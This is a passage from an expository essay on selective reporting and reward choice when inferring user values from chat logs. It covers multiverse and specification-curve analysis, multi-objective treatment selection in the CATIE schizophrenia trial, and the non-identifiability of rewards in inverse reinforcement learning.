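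Real effects also come out too large. Suppose hedging truly improves one reward by 0.10. The significance threshold is 0.124, so any significant result in the right direction overestimates the effect. This happens in about 35% of logs, and the estimate in those logs averages 0.17. If the true effect is 0.02, only 6% of logs give a significant result. The estimates in those logs are about seven times too large on average, and nearly one in five has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors, and recommend that researchers calculate both for their own studies. They acknowledge that the hard part is finding a plausible true effect from outside the data. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, objects that Gelman has since described the calculations as mainly rhetorical and said he wouldn't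 use them in practice. That is a fair objection to the recommendation, but it doesn't affect the figures above.

These problems arise even with a single reward fixed in advance, and choosing among several makes them worse. If each of the 20 rewards had a true effect of 0.10, the largest estimate would average about 0.22.

More data makes the false differences smaller but doesn't make false discoveries less likely. With a million sessions, the standard error falls to 0.002, and the largest of 20 null differences in hedging's favour averages less than 0.004, which is too small to matter. But the threshold for significance falls at the same rate, so the chance of at least one false discovery is still 64%. The guarantees for reward-free exploration limit how far an estimate can be from the truth, but they don't limit the chance that an analyst will report a tiny difference as real when it isn't.

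### When the rewards overlap

Real rewards aren't independent. A user who stays longer has more time to ask follow-up questions, and two reward models trained on similar labels will tend to like the same transcripts. Simmons and colleagues point out that the inflation shrinks as outcomes become more alike, since two identical outcomes amount to one test. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* therefore calculates the chance that all the measures fall short of the threshold together, instead of multiplying separate chances. For 20 rewards and no real effect, with the same correlation between every pair, the figures are roughly these:

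| | Independent | Correlated at 0.5 | Correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one significant result | 64% | 42% | 16% |
| Average largest difference in hedging's favour | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Significant results per log, in logs that have any | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |

The bottom row is easy to misread. Correlation means that fewer logs contain a false discovery, but the average across all logs is still one in 20 tests, so false discoveries tend to occur together. An analyst who finds that return rate, session length and follow-up questions all favour hedging may count three confirmations, when a single chance split of users between the two groups produced all three results.

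### The rewards nobody hears about

Besides producing false discoveries and exaggerated effects, selective reporting can mislead by omission, even if every published number is accurate. Suppose hedging brings more users back but also lowers thumbs-up ratings. A paper that reports only the return rate would give readers the wrong idea of how users respond to hedging. Readers also can't correct for the number of rewards the analyst tried, because they don't know whether it was two or 200.

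*Bestiary of Questionable Research Practices in Psychology* (Nagy, Hergert and colleagues, 2025) lists 40 such practices and reviews earlier estimates of how common they are. In one American survey, the share of psychologists who admitted to having used a practice at least once ranged from 1.7% to 66.5%, depending on the practice. A German survey that reworded the questions and accounted for how often people repeated each practice produced prevalence estimates about a fifth as high. Rates among people who work with rewards could be quite different.

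### One analysis, honestly run

An analyst who tested only the return rate can still report an inflated finding. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that running a single test isn't enough if the analyst would have run a different one on different data. A p-value describes how often chance would produce such a result across all the datasets that might have turned up, so it has to account for what the analyst would have done with each of them.

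Suppose an analyst can choose between two rewards, return rate and session length. The analyst plots both, sees that the gap in return rates looks bigger, and tests only that gap at the 5% level. If the gap in session length had looked bigger, the analyst would have tested that instead. Because the analyst always tests the more promising reward, the false-positive rate for independent rewards is 9.75%, the same as if the analyst had tested both and reported the better result.

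An analyst may search for a reward that fits the data without realising it. The analyst might read some transcripts, notice users thanking the assistant for its candour and saying they'll be back, and conclude that the return rate is the obvious measure. If hedged sessions had been longer, the analyst could have said that candour keeps people talking, or, if they had been shorter, that people were getting what they needed sooner. The idea that users value candour fits all of these results, and in each case the matching reward would have seemed like the only sensible choice.

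Gelman and Loken's main examples are two studies of fertility that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. One reported that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, based on comparing days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The other, on voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. The clothing study reported an overall effect, while the voting study reported opposite effects for single and married women. Either team could have adopted the other's rules and cited a published precedent. Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers weren't searching for statistically significant results. They regret having used the word "fishing" for such work, because people who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the criticism doesn't apply to them.

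A researcher who accepts that the paper would have been different with different data can't also claim that luck would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Some researchers might answer that the paper should depend on the data, because its job is to report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for this answer.

### Writing the hypothesis last

The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term "HARKing", short for hypothesising after the results are known, in *HARKing* (1998). Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt*, distinguishes three forms, each with a counterpart in work with rewards. The analyst might see the return rates and then write that the study set out to test whether users value hedging. They might search the literature afterwards, find a paper that links return visits to trust, and cite it as the source of the prediction. Or they might have expected hedging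 to earn more thumbs-up, found that it didn't, and left the failed prediction out of the report.

Choosing the reward late does the most harm to claims about values, where the choice also determines the finding. If the gap had been larger for thumbs-up, the analyst could have written up the opposite prediction, and the paper would have looked just as well supported.

### What happens when many teams get the same data

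*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) tested what researchers actually do with their freedom to choose an analysis, whereas simulations show what they could do. Twenty-nine teams used the same records, covering 146,028 pairings of football players and referees, to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Twenty of the 29 teams found a significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their statistical expertise nor other analysts' ratings of their methods explained the spread in results.

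The range overstates the disagreement because the two highest estimates were very imprecise (the interval around 2.93 ran from 0.11 to 78.66). Without them, the range is 0.89 to 1.71. All but two of the 29 estimates were above 1. The teams differed most in whether they could call the effect significant, and a team working alone would have published only its own answer.

The spread in the teams' estimates shows how much room there is for an analyst who wants a particular answer, but it isn't direct evidence of inflation, since the teams had little to gain from a significant result. Silberzahn and colleagues stress that the estimates would have varied even if every team had fixed its analysis before seeing the data. The teams also had less freedom than an analyst choosing a reward, because all of them had to use red cards as the outcome. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers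 Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* asks how the results would change if teams could also choose which of the referees' decisions to study, which would be much closer to choosing a reward.

### Inferring what is in people's heads

A second many-team study, *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to the problem of inferring values, because its teams had to work out hidden mental quantities from behaviour. Unlike the football study, it also had an answer key. Twenty students watched clouds of moving dots and pressed a button to show which way the dots were drifting. The experimenters made the task easier or harder, told the students to be fast or accurate, and sometimes made one direction twice as common as the other. They built 14 datasets from the results, each comparing two conditions.

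Seventeen teams of experts received only the choices and reaction times. For each dataset, they had to say whether the conditions differed in four respects: how easy the task was, how cautious people were, whether they leaned towards one button, and how long they spent on things other than deciding, such as moving a finger. Most teams used models in which evidence builds up in a person's mind until it reaches a threshold that triggers a response. A higher threshold means more caution, and a faster build-up means an easier task.

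The 17 teams used 17 different procedures. On average they got 71% of the answers right, and individual teams ranged from 62% to 84%. Dutilh and colleagues found the overlap between teams reassuring, and most questions had a clear majority answer. But 29 of the 56 correct answers were "no difference", so a team that gave that answer every time would have scored 52%.

The experts' choice of model influenced which mistakes they made about the same students' behavior. When the experimenters changed only whether the students were told to be fast or accurate, teams using diffusion models tended to find that the students also spent longer on seeing the dots and pressing the button. Teams using the linear ballistic accumulator tended to find that the task had become easier. Conclusions from the simple diffusion models and the linear ballistic accumulator agreed only 62% of the time.

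The answer key also depended on the researchers' assumptions. Telling people to be accurate might make them try harder as well as wait longer, in which case the teams that reported an easier task were right. Dutilh and colleagues rescored the answers on that assumption, leaving out three datasets where it gave no clear answer. A team that had used no formal model then scored highest, at 91%. On another assumption, that careful people also take longer to press the button, the original winner's score fell from 84% to 68%. Comparisons of methods for learning rewards have the same problem, since which method scores best can depend on the standard the researcher chooses.

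These specialists didn't know the answers and didn't favour any result. An analyst who infers values from a chat log often does favour one, and has no known answers to check the inference against.

### The case for looking first

Researchers find good measures largely by looking at data. Han and colleagues compared the signals in Meta's log and learned that Love reactions predicted retention better than thumbs-up. Zhu and colleagues had to try one weighting to find out that it made users write less. Gelman and Loken, despite their criticism, say of their own work that "our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time".

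A late choice also has a statistical defence. If only one of several reasonable measures gives a significant result, it may well be the least noisy of them. Gelman and Loken take this argument from Humphreys and colleagues, who think that may be true but that it is still a mistake to draw conclusions from that measure alone. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* considers power (the chance of detecting a real effect) as well as false positives, both of which increase when researchers try more measures.

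The chat example suggests that this is a bad trade-off. With one reward fixed in advance, the chance of a significant result is 35% if the true effect is 0.10 and 5% if there is no effect, so a significant result is seven times as likely if the effect is real. With 20 independent rewards, at least one significant result is almost certain if every true effect is 0.10, but the chance is still 64% if there are no effects. Finding one is then only about 1.6 times as likely if the effects are real, so it is very weak evidence that they are.

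Rubin (2019) objects more broadly in *The Costs of HARKing*, arguing that each of 12 harms Kerr attributed to the practice is misconceived, has another cause, lacks evidence, or overlooks the protection of peer review and open data. He considers it premature to blame late hypotheses for psychology's low replication rates. He may be right about that, but the arithmetic for the chat log doesn't depend on it. Open data would let a critic recompute all 20 rewards, but the critic would first have to suspect that there were 20. Simmons and colleagues doubt that readers would go to the trouble.

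"We all should of course engage in exploratory research," write Simmons and colleagues, who ask only that researchers either report it as exploratory or follow it with an exact repeat of the analysis that worked. Proper reporting means listing every measure, including those that showed no effect. In the chat study, the analyst would have to write that they computed 20 rewards, that hedged answers did better on some and direct answers on others, and that they singled out the return rate because it showed a large gap between the two. Having disclosed this, the analyst could still suggest testing return rates on next month's users, but could hardly claim that users value hedged answers.

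## The view that every reasonable reward should be reported

Reporting all 20 results is honest, but readers still have to work out what follows from them. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) faced this problem in medicine in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*. Their log came from a finished trial of schizophrenia drugs and included measurements of each patient's symptoms, weight and quality of life. A drug that does well on one of these may do badly on another, and they write that there is often "no obviously correct way" to define the reward. The right choice depends on what patients and doctors want, which we can't determine from the trial data.

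In preference elicitation, a doctor asks a patient how much they would mind gaining weight, turns the answer into a reward and computes the best drug for it. This takes time and is hard to do accurately, and the patient gets a single recommendation with no way of telling whether a slightly different answer would have changed it. Lizotte and colleagues therefore compute the best drug for every possible preference, then show which preferences make each drug a good choice. They call this inverse preference elicitation.

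### Which preferences favour which treatment

With two rewards, a single number δ between 0 and 1 can describe a preference:

r = (1 − δ) × r₀ + δ × r₁

Suppose r₀ scores symptoms and r₁ scores weight, with higher numbers better on both. A patient with δ = 0 cares only about symptoms, and one with δ = 1 cares only about weight. Lizotte and colleagues give an example with four treatments, here called A to D.

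| Treatment | r₀ | r₁ | Value for a patient with preference δ | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.6δ | δ is below 0.43 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.1δ | δ is between 0.43 and 0.75 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5δ | δ is above 0.75 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1δ | never |

Each treatment's value is a straight line in δ, and the best available value at each δ is the highest of these lines. As δ increases, the best value falls from 0.80 to 0.54 along A's line, rises to 0.58 along B's, then rises to 0.70 along C's. A and B cross where 0.8 − 0.6δ equals 0.5 + 0.1δ, which gives δ = 0.43. D is always 0.2 below B, so no weighting of these two rewards would justify choosing it. A patient whose δ is about 0.4 can see that A and B are nearly tied, and might choose between them based on cost or how often they would have to take a pill.

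The same calculation works for the chat log, where direct answers led by three percentage points on thumbs-up and hedged answers led by seven on return visits. If δ is the weight on return visits, direct answers are better below δ = 0.3 and hedged answers are better above it. Hedging is therefore better for anyone who values a return visit at more than three-sevenths of a thumbs-up. An analyst could report this threshold without claiming to know what users value.

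The figure of 0.3 is uncertain, though. If the true gap in thumbs-up were one standard error larger than the recorded gap, and the true gap in return visits one standard error smaller, the switch would come at about 0.56. If both errors were reversed, it would come at about 0.10. Lizotte and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure this uncertainty.

### Two rounds of treatment

Patients with a chronic illness often try one drug and then another, so the value of the first drug depends partly on what comes next. Fitted-Q iteration handles this by working backwards through the log with a series of regressions. The steps below are for a trial with two rounds of treatment, one reward and an outcome measured at the end.

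1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from a patient's condition at the start of round two and the drug they took then.
2. For each patient, find the round-two drug with the highest predicted outcome and record that prediction.
3. Fit a second regression that predicts the recorded numbers from the patient's condition at the start of round one and their first drug.
4. Recommend the first drug with the highest prediction.

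With two rewards, step 1 needs only one regression per reward, because the coefficients for any mix of the rewards are the same mix of the two sets of coefficients. Step 2 gives each patient a bent line like the one in the four-treatment example. Every patient's line is straight between one bend and the next, so step 3 needs a regression only at each bend. With 1,000 patients and four drugs there could be 3,000 bends, which a computer can handle, but the number can grow exponentially as the trial adds rounds. Lizotte and colleagues also extended the method to three rewards, where the possible preferences fill a triangle instead of a line.

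The schizophrenia trial, known as CATIE, lasted 18 months and assigned most patients at random to one of five drugs. Patients who stopped taking the first drug could switch to another, chosen at random from a list that depended on why they had stopped. Lizotte and colleagues converted each measurement to a percentile so that the rewards would have comparable units.

In the analysis of only symptoms and weight, olanzapine was the best first drug for patients who cared only about symptoms, and ziprasidone for those who cared only about weight. Perphenazine and quetiapine were never the best first choice, whatever the patient's symptoms or preferences. For patients whose first drug hadn't worked, clozapine was best unless they cared a great deal about weight. For those who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, risperidone suited intermediate preferences.

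With quality of life added, the analysis could no longer rule out any first drug for every patient. The earlier finding that a drug was "never the best choice" applied only to the two rewards in the first analysis. For patients who had stopped because of side effects, the recommended drug still depended mainly on the weight given to body mass. How the patient divided the remaining weight between symptoms and quality of life usually made no difference, perhaps because people whose symptoms are under control tend to live better.

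The ranges of δ also depend on the units. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the body-mass score by 50, the ranges that favoured two of the three competing drugs became very narrow and lay near δ = 0. The drugs kept their order, but a reader who glanced at the plot would have thought that ziprasidone suited almost everybody. The width of a drug's range therefore doesn't show how many patients would want it.

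### Moderate treatments and changing minds

Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, identify two weaknesses in this approach. It assumes that a patient's preferences stay the same, though someone who has lived with a side effect may come to mind it more or less. It also rules out moderate treatments too readily. Suppose three drugs score (1, 9), (9, 1) and (4.9, 4.9) on two rewards. With equal weights, the two extreme drugs score 5 and the moderate one scores 4.9, and with any other weights, one of the extreme drugs scores even higher. The moderate drug is therefore never the best, yet a patient who judges each drug by its worse score would choose it.

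Lizotte and Laber drop the weighted sum and keep every drug unless another beats it on all the rewards. They also allow preferences to change between rounds. In a further version, they ignore differences too small to matter in practice, so a drug scoring (4.6, 4.6) would stay on the list beside the one scoring (4.9, 4.9). A doctor might want the lower-scoring drug for a patient allergic to the other.

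They applied these rules to CATIE's 1,460 patients. With weighted sums, the analysis recommended an average of 2.26 of the five first-round drugs. Dropping the weighted sum and allowing for changing preferences raised the average to 4.14, and ignoring differences of less than 2.5 percentile points raised it to 4.30. Lizotte and Laber count the extra choice as an advantage. That is debatable, since knowing that four of the five drugs are reasonable doesn't help a doctor much in deciding which to prescribe. A stricter rule, which keeps a drug only if it remains reasonable whatever the patient chooses in the second round, lowered the average to 2.56.

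Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, give an algorithm that lists every policy that no other policy beats on all the rewards, and they test it on an engineering problem. Studies of sepsis records have taken a simpler approach, swapping one reward for another. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, return to asking patients what they want. Before each round, they estimate each patient's preference from a questionnaire and use it to weigh a drug's benefits against its toxicity. In their example, a student with epilepsy accepts a higher risk of seizures, and so gives up driving, to keep a clear head for classes, then reverses the decision after moving to the suburbs. So far they have tested the method only in simulations.

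### Running every analysis

All this work varies what counts as a good outcome but holds fixed how researchers measure each outcome and which patients they include. Those choices can matter as much. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency*, proposed addressing them with multiverse analysis, in which a researcher lists the reasonable options at each step of preparing the data, builds a dataset for every combination, and runs the same test on all of them.

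Steegen et al. used the study of fertility and voting that Gelman and Loken had criticised as their demonstration. In the first of its two samples, 275 women answered questions about religion, their menstrual cycles and their relationships. The original paper reported that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. identified five arbitrary choices behind that result. There were five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate when the next period would begin, three ways to divide women into single and attached, three rules for leaving out women with irregular cycles, and two for leaving out women who were unsure of their dates. Where they could, they took these options from the original research group's earlier papers. The choices give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, but 60 are self-contradictory,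 which leaves 120.

Only seven of the 120 datasets gave a significant result. A second sample, of 502 women, allowed 210 combinations and included political questions.

| Outcome | Original p-value | Significant results in the multiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first sample | 0.012 | 6% of 120 |
| Religiosity, second sample | 0.004 | 42% of 210 |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% of 210 |
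| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% of 210 |

Steegen et al. also plotted which choices led to which results. For social attitudes, most of the variation came from a badly worded question. One of its answers was "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or an attached one. The result was nearly always significant when the researchers counted these women as single and never significant when they counted them as attached. A clearer question would have removed the choice and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 datasets. A multiverse is probably most useful for showing researchers what to fix before they collect more data.

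Later multiverses are often much larger. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalysed a study, co-written by Cassee, of how automated testing and building of code affects the way programmers review each other's work. They found nine decisions with at least one equally defensible alternative, which gave 3,072 analyses. Six of these reproduced the published results, and each of the nine decisions could reverse a finding.

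### One test for the whole curve

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also ran the experiment with the Beatles song, developed a method similar to the multiverse in *Specification Curve*. A specification is one complete set of analytic choices. The researcher lists every specification that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots the results. According to Method Atlas' guide to the technique, also titled *Specification Curve*, the usual plot has an upper panel showing the estimates from smallest to largest and a grid beneath showing which choices produced each one. If all the large estimates come from one way of measuring the outcome, readers can easily see that in the grid.

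The last step is a joint test of whether the results as a whole are inconsistent with no effect. In the chat example, an analyst could randomly shuffle the labels "direct" and "hedged" among the 1,000 sessions and recompute all 20 rewards. Shuffling removes any real effect of hedging but preserves the correlations between rewards, because each session keeps its thumbs-up, length and return visit. After several thousand shuffles, the analyst knows how often chance alone produces at least as many significant results as the real log did. If the 20 rewards are independent, chance produces four or more in about 1.6% of logs. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, it does so in about 8%, so the same four results are much weaker evidence.

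Simonsohn and colleagues tried the technique on three published findings and judged one robust, one weak and one not robust at all. For a set of rewards, however, a small p-value from the joint test suggests only that hedging changed something, not that the change was good. A joint test based on the median effect could also miss large effects in opposite directions. If hedging strongly raised ten rewards and strongly lowered the other ten, the median would be close to zero.

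### Poor analyses, misleading shares and the choice of list

Adding analyses can make a report worse. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, warn against treating options as interchangeable when they aren't. One option may measure the outcome less well than another, estimate a different effect, or be less likely to detect an effect. Suppose hedging improves one careful measure, such as users' scores on a quiz about what they were told, by 0.30 standard deviations, and has no effect on 19 cruder ones. With 500 sessions in each group, the quiz will almost certainly give a significant result, and the other 19 measures will give about one more by chance. Readers will see two significant results out of 20 and conclude that the finding is fragile, even though the one good measure detected a real effect.

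The share of significant results depends on which options are on the list, so it isn't the probability that an effect is real. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, discusses the mistake of treating it as one under the name "illusion of probability". The 49% for social attitudes, for example, doesn't mean roughly even odds that the effect is real. If Steegen et al. had left out the option of counting dating women as attached, the share would have risen to about 74% without any new data. The analyses also reuse the same women's answers, so a chance pattern in those answers can turn up in dozens of results at once.

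Someone still has to decide which rewards count as reasonable. Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute over how teenagers' use of digital technology relates to their well-being. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three datasets in 2019 and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same datasets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Researchers can also run a multiverse and leave it out of the paper if the results are inconvenient. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes asking many researchers to suggest the options, so that no single team can add or drop them to suit itself. Language models can now generate long lists of analyses too, but these aren't necessarily fairer than shorter lists.

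### What the defenders say

Gelman co-wrote both the 2016 multiverse paper and the later one with Rohrer and Hullman, which accepts most of these objections. Rohrer and colleagues reply that the objections matter more or less depending on what the multiverse is for. If it is meant to criticize a published study, it only has to show that the researchers could plausibly have reached another answer, so it may include every analysis they might have tried. If it is meant to persuade, it works only if readers accept the list of analyses. Rohrer used one this way to argue that birth order makes little difference to traits such as risk-taking, and almost every specification supported that conclusion. The objections are most serious when the multiverse is meant to find the right answer, because the analyses must then all address the same question.

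The football study shows how much this last condition matters. Rohrer and colleagues cite a 2021 reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl, who found that much of the disagreement among the 29 teams disappears if one counts only the analyses that plausibly address the same question. Some of what looked like uncertainty about referees came from teams interpreting the organisers' question differently.

Steegen et al. answer the charge of subjectivity by arguing that reporting a single arbitrary choice is no less subjective and much more misleading. Rohrer and colleagues add that a multiverse has a practical advantage over statistical correction for multiple tests, because it doesn't require a record of which analyses the researchers ran. They recommend using the method without taking it too seriously, and compare it to the textbook formula for the error in an opinion poll. The formula usually understates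 the error because it doesn't account for people who refuse to answer or misreport, but pollsters still find it a useful baseline.

### Two kinds of disagreement

For rewards, this argument depends largely on whether the candidates are meant to measure the same thing. Suppose the analyst counts return visits within five, seven or ten days. Nobody has a preference for seven days over ten, so these are three attempts to measure whether users come back. If hedging does better at seven days and worse at five and ten, the finding is fragile, and the analyst shouldn't claim that hedging brings people back.

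If hedging increases both return visits and complaints, both measures may still be sound. The company may care more about return visits while users care more about whatever they are complaining about, and that conflict is the finding. Averaging the two rewards, or counting how many favour hedging, would hide it. A joint test would also hide it, because it treats the whole list of rewards as evidence on one question.

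Analysts can report both kinds of disagreement if they keep the two separate. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend running separate multiverses when it is unclear whether the options are equivalent, and this advice applies to rewards too. For the chat log, an analyst might define return visits in three ways and user approval in three ways, then calculate the weight at which hedging becomes the better policy for each of the nine pairs. If all nine weights fell between 0.2 and 0.4, readers could apply their own preferences with some confidence. If the weights ranged from 0 to 1, the measurements would be too unreliable for anyone to choose a policy based on their preferences.

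Sorting rewards into these groups takes judgment, because the logged data can only partly show which rewards belong together. In CATIE, symptoms and quality of life mostly led to the same recommendation, but they are different outcomes, and a new drug might improve only one. A thumbs-up could be a noisy measure of the satisfaction that also brings people back, or it could reflect something else, such as politeness. Short et al. (2026), in *MultiCurious*, observe that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theory behind them. An analyst might therefore say that two rewards measure the same thing if they agree, but that they express different preferences if they don't. Rohrer and colleagues warn that researchers may decide which analyses are equivalent based on whether they support the desired result.

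Even a well-sorted report doesn't show which preferences people have. Lizotte and colleagues say they are not trying to recover anyone's reward. CATIE assigned its drugs at random, so the record of who took which drug doesn't reveal what the patients wanted. A patient can use the analysis to find which drug suits a given δ, but has to supply that δ.

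## The view that the log cannot say which reward is right

A doctor might try to work out a patient's δ from the patient's choices. If a patient knows how treatments A to D score on symptoms and weight, and picks A, the doctor can infer that δ is below 0.43, because B or C would suit a patient with a higher δ better. But the doctor can't tell whether δ is 0.05 or 0.40, even after watching the patient pick A every month for ten years, because a patient with either value would pick A every time.

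People who hold the fourth view think this is the main obstacle to claims about values, and that better statistics won't remove it. Increasing the data from 1,000 chat sessions to ten million would cut the standard error of the gap in return rates from about 3.1 percentage points to about 0.03. But the data still wouldn't show whether users came back out of trust or because the hedge hadn't answered their question. This is a failure of identifiability, which more data of the same kind can't fix.

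### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed behaviour is the best possible for the unknown reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards that meet this condition for a given policy. The set is large, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. Martin notes in a university lecture that the set even includes a reward of zero for everything.

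Suppose a user always asks the chatbot for train times and never opens the timetable. Asking is the best choice if it is worth 5 and the timetable is worth 1, or if they are worth 5 and 4.9. If both are worth 0, both choices are equally good, so always asking is still optimal. Ng and Russell deal with this by choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also favour simple rewards by adding a penalty that pushes the reward towards zero in most states. These rules produce a definite answer, but the user's behaviour doesn't support a wide margin over a narrow one.

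Rewards can also differ in more interesting ways and still lead to the same behaviour. Designers often add extra rewards for progress to help a program learn faster, and they don't want these to change what it finally does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a safe way to do this, known as potential shaping:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The state before a step is s, and the state after it is s′. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, but it must be zero where an episode ends.

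Suppose a chatbot lets its user choose between a quick answer and a clarifying question followed by a fuller answer. The user always chooses the question. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 just after the question and 0 elsewhere.

| | Original reward r | Shaped reward r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 5 | 5 |
| Clarifying question | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Fuller answer | 8 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Total for the quick answer | 5 | 5 |
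| Total for the question and fuller answer | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 9 − 0.9 × 2 = 7.2 |

The totals match because the 10 points subtracted at the second step are worth 9 at the first, which cancels the bonus. Under r, the user puts up with the question to get a good answer, while under r′ the user enjoys the question and slightly dislikes the answer. A paper reporting that users value clarifying questions for their own sake would therefore be right under r′ and wrong under r, and both rewards would fit the data however many users made this choice. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

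Preference labels leave a different gap because they don't determine the zero level of each prompt's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes neither the preferences nor the ideal policy for RLHF, so any of the resulting rewards will do for training.

Averages across prompts are less safe. In the invented log, one reward model gave direct answers an average of 1.9 and hedged answers 1.2. Suppose that 260 of the 500 direct sessions were about trains, compared with 240 of the 500 hedged ones, a difference that random assignment can easily produce. Subtracting 20 from the score of every answer about trains lowers the direct average to −8.5 and the hedged average to −8.4, so hedged answers now score higher. The altered reward model still predicts every preference label as well as the original.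 An analyst can avoid this problem by comparing only answers to the same prompt.

### What people want and how they pursue it

So far we have assumed that the user is good at getting what they want. The link between relabeling and inverse reinforcement learning needs the same assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without it. They split a person's policy, which is all an observer sees, into a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into the policy, including the person's biases, habits and mistakes.

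Suppose a user opens the chatbot at one o'clock every morning. The user may value late conversations and pursue them sensibly, value sleep but lack self-control, or not care either way and act out of habit. The behaviour is even consistent with a user who hates the chatbot and always does the opposite of what would make them happy.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. So even a perfect record of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward. They also apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that an AI system acting for this person has no policy that is safe under every reward. For any policy it follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as it could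 in the worst case.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. They argue in three steps that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help identify the right reward.

1. Any correct pair must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward does exactly that. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
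2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another pays 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and has a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. A realistic pair is more complicated, because it must describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to account for that difference and a great many others.

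Simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite either. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows only slightly. Someone who loves late conversations and seeks them out is therefore about as simple to describe as someone who hates them and does the opposite of what they want.

The proofs cover the absurd pairs and the reversed reward. They assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the intended pair has the shortest code. The third step is only a conjecture. The evidence for it includes studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and others in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

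The log contains no evidence against the idea that a user always does the opposite of what they want. We reject that idea because of what we already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want. Other explanations are harder to dismiss, such as that the late-night user lacks self-control. If that is true, counting their return visits as a success would be a mistake. Asking the user may help, but an answer is also behaviour, and the analyst has to assume that the user knows what they want and reports it honestly.

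### Two models of how people judge

Most preference learning includes an assumption about the planner. When people compare short segments of behaviour, researchers usually assume that they add up the rewards in each segment and choose between the totals according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return. They propose that people instead judge segments by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available. When every action has one certain outcome:

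regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V\*(end))

V\* is the highest total reward obtainable from a state onwards. Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its destination. One segment takes it two steps closer, and another takes it two steps further away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will split evenly between them. The regret of the first segment is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4, so the regret model predicts that about 98% of people will prefer the first segment.

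Preferences based on partial return can also stay the same when a change in the reward reverses the task. If each step earned 1 point instead of costing 1, the best policy would be to drive around forever. Both partial returns would rise from −2 to 2, and the model would still predict an even split. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret would reveal which policies are best, while preferences based on partial return sometimes wouldn't. Even preferences based on regret are guaranteed to identify only the best policies, not the reward itself.

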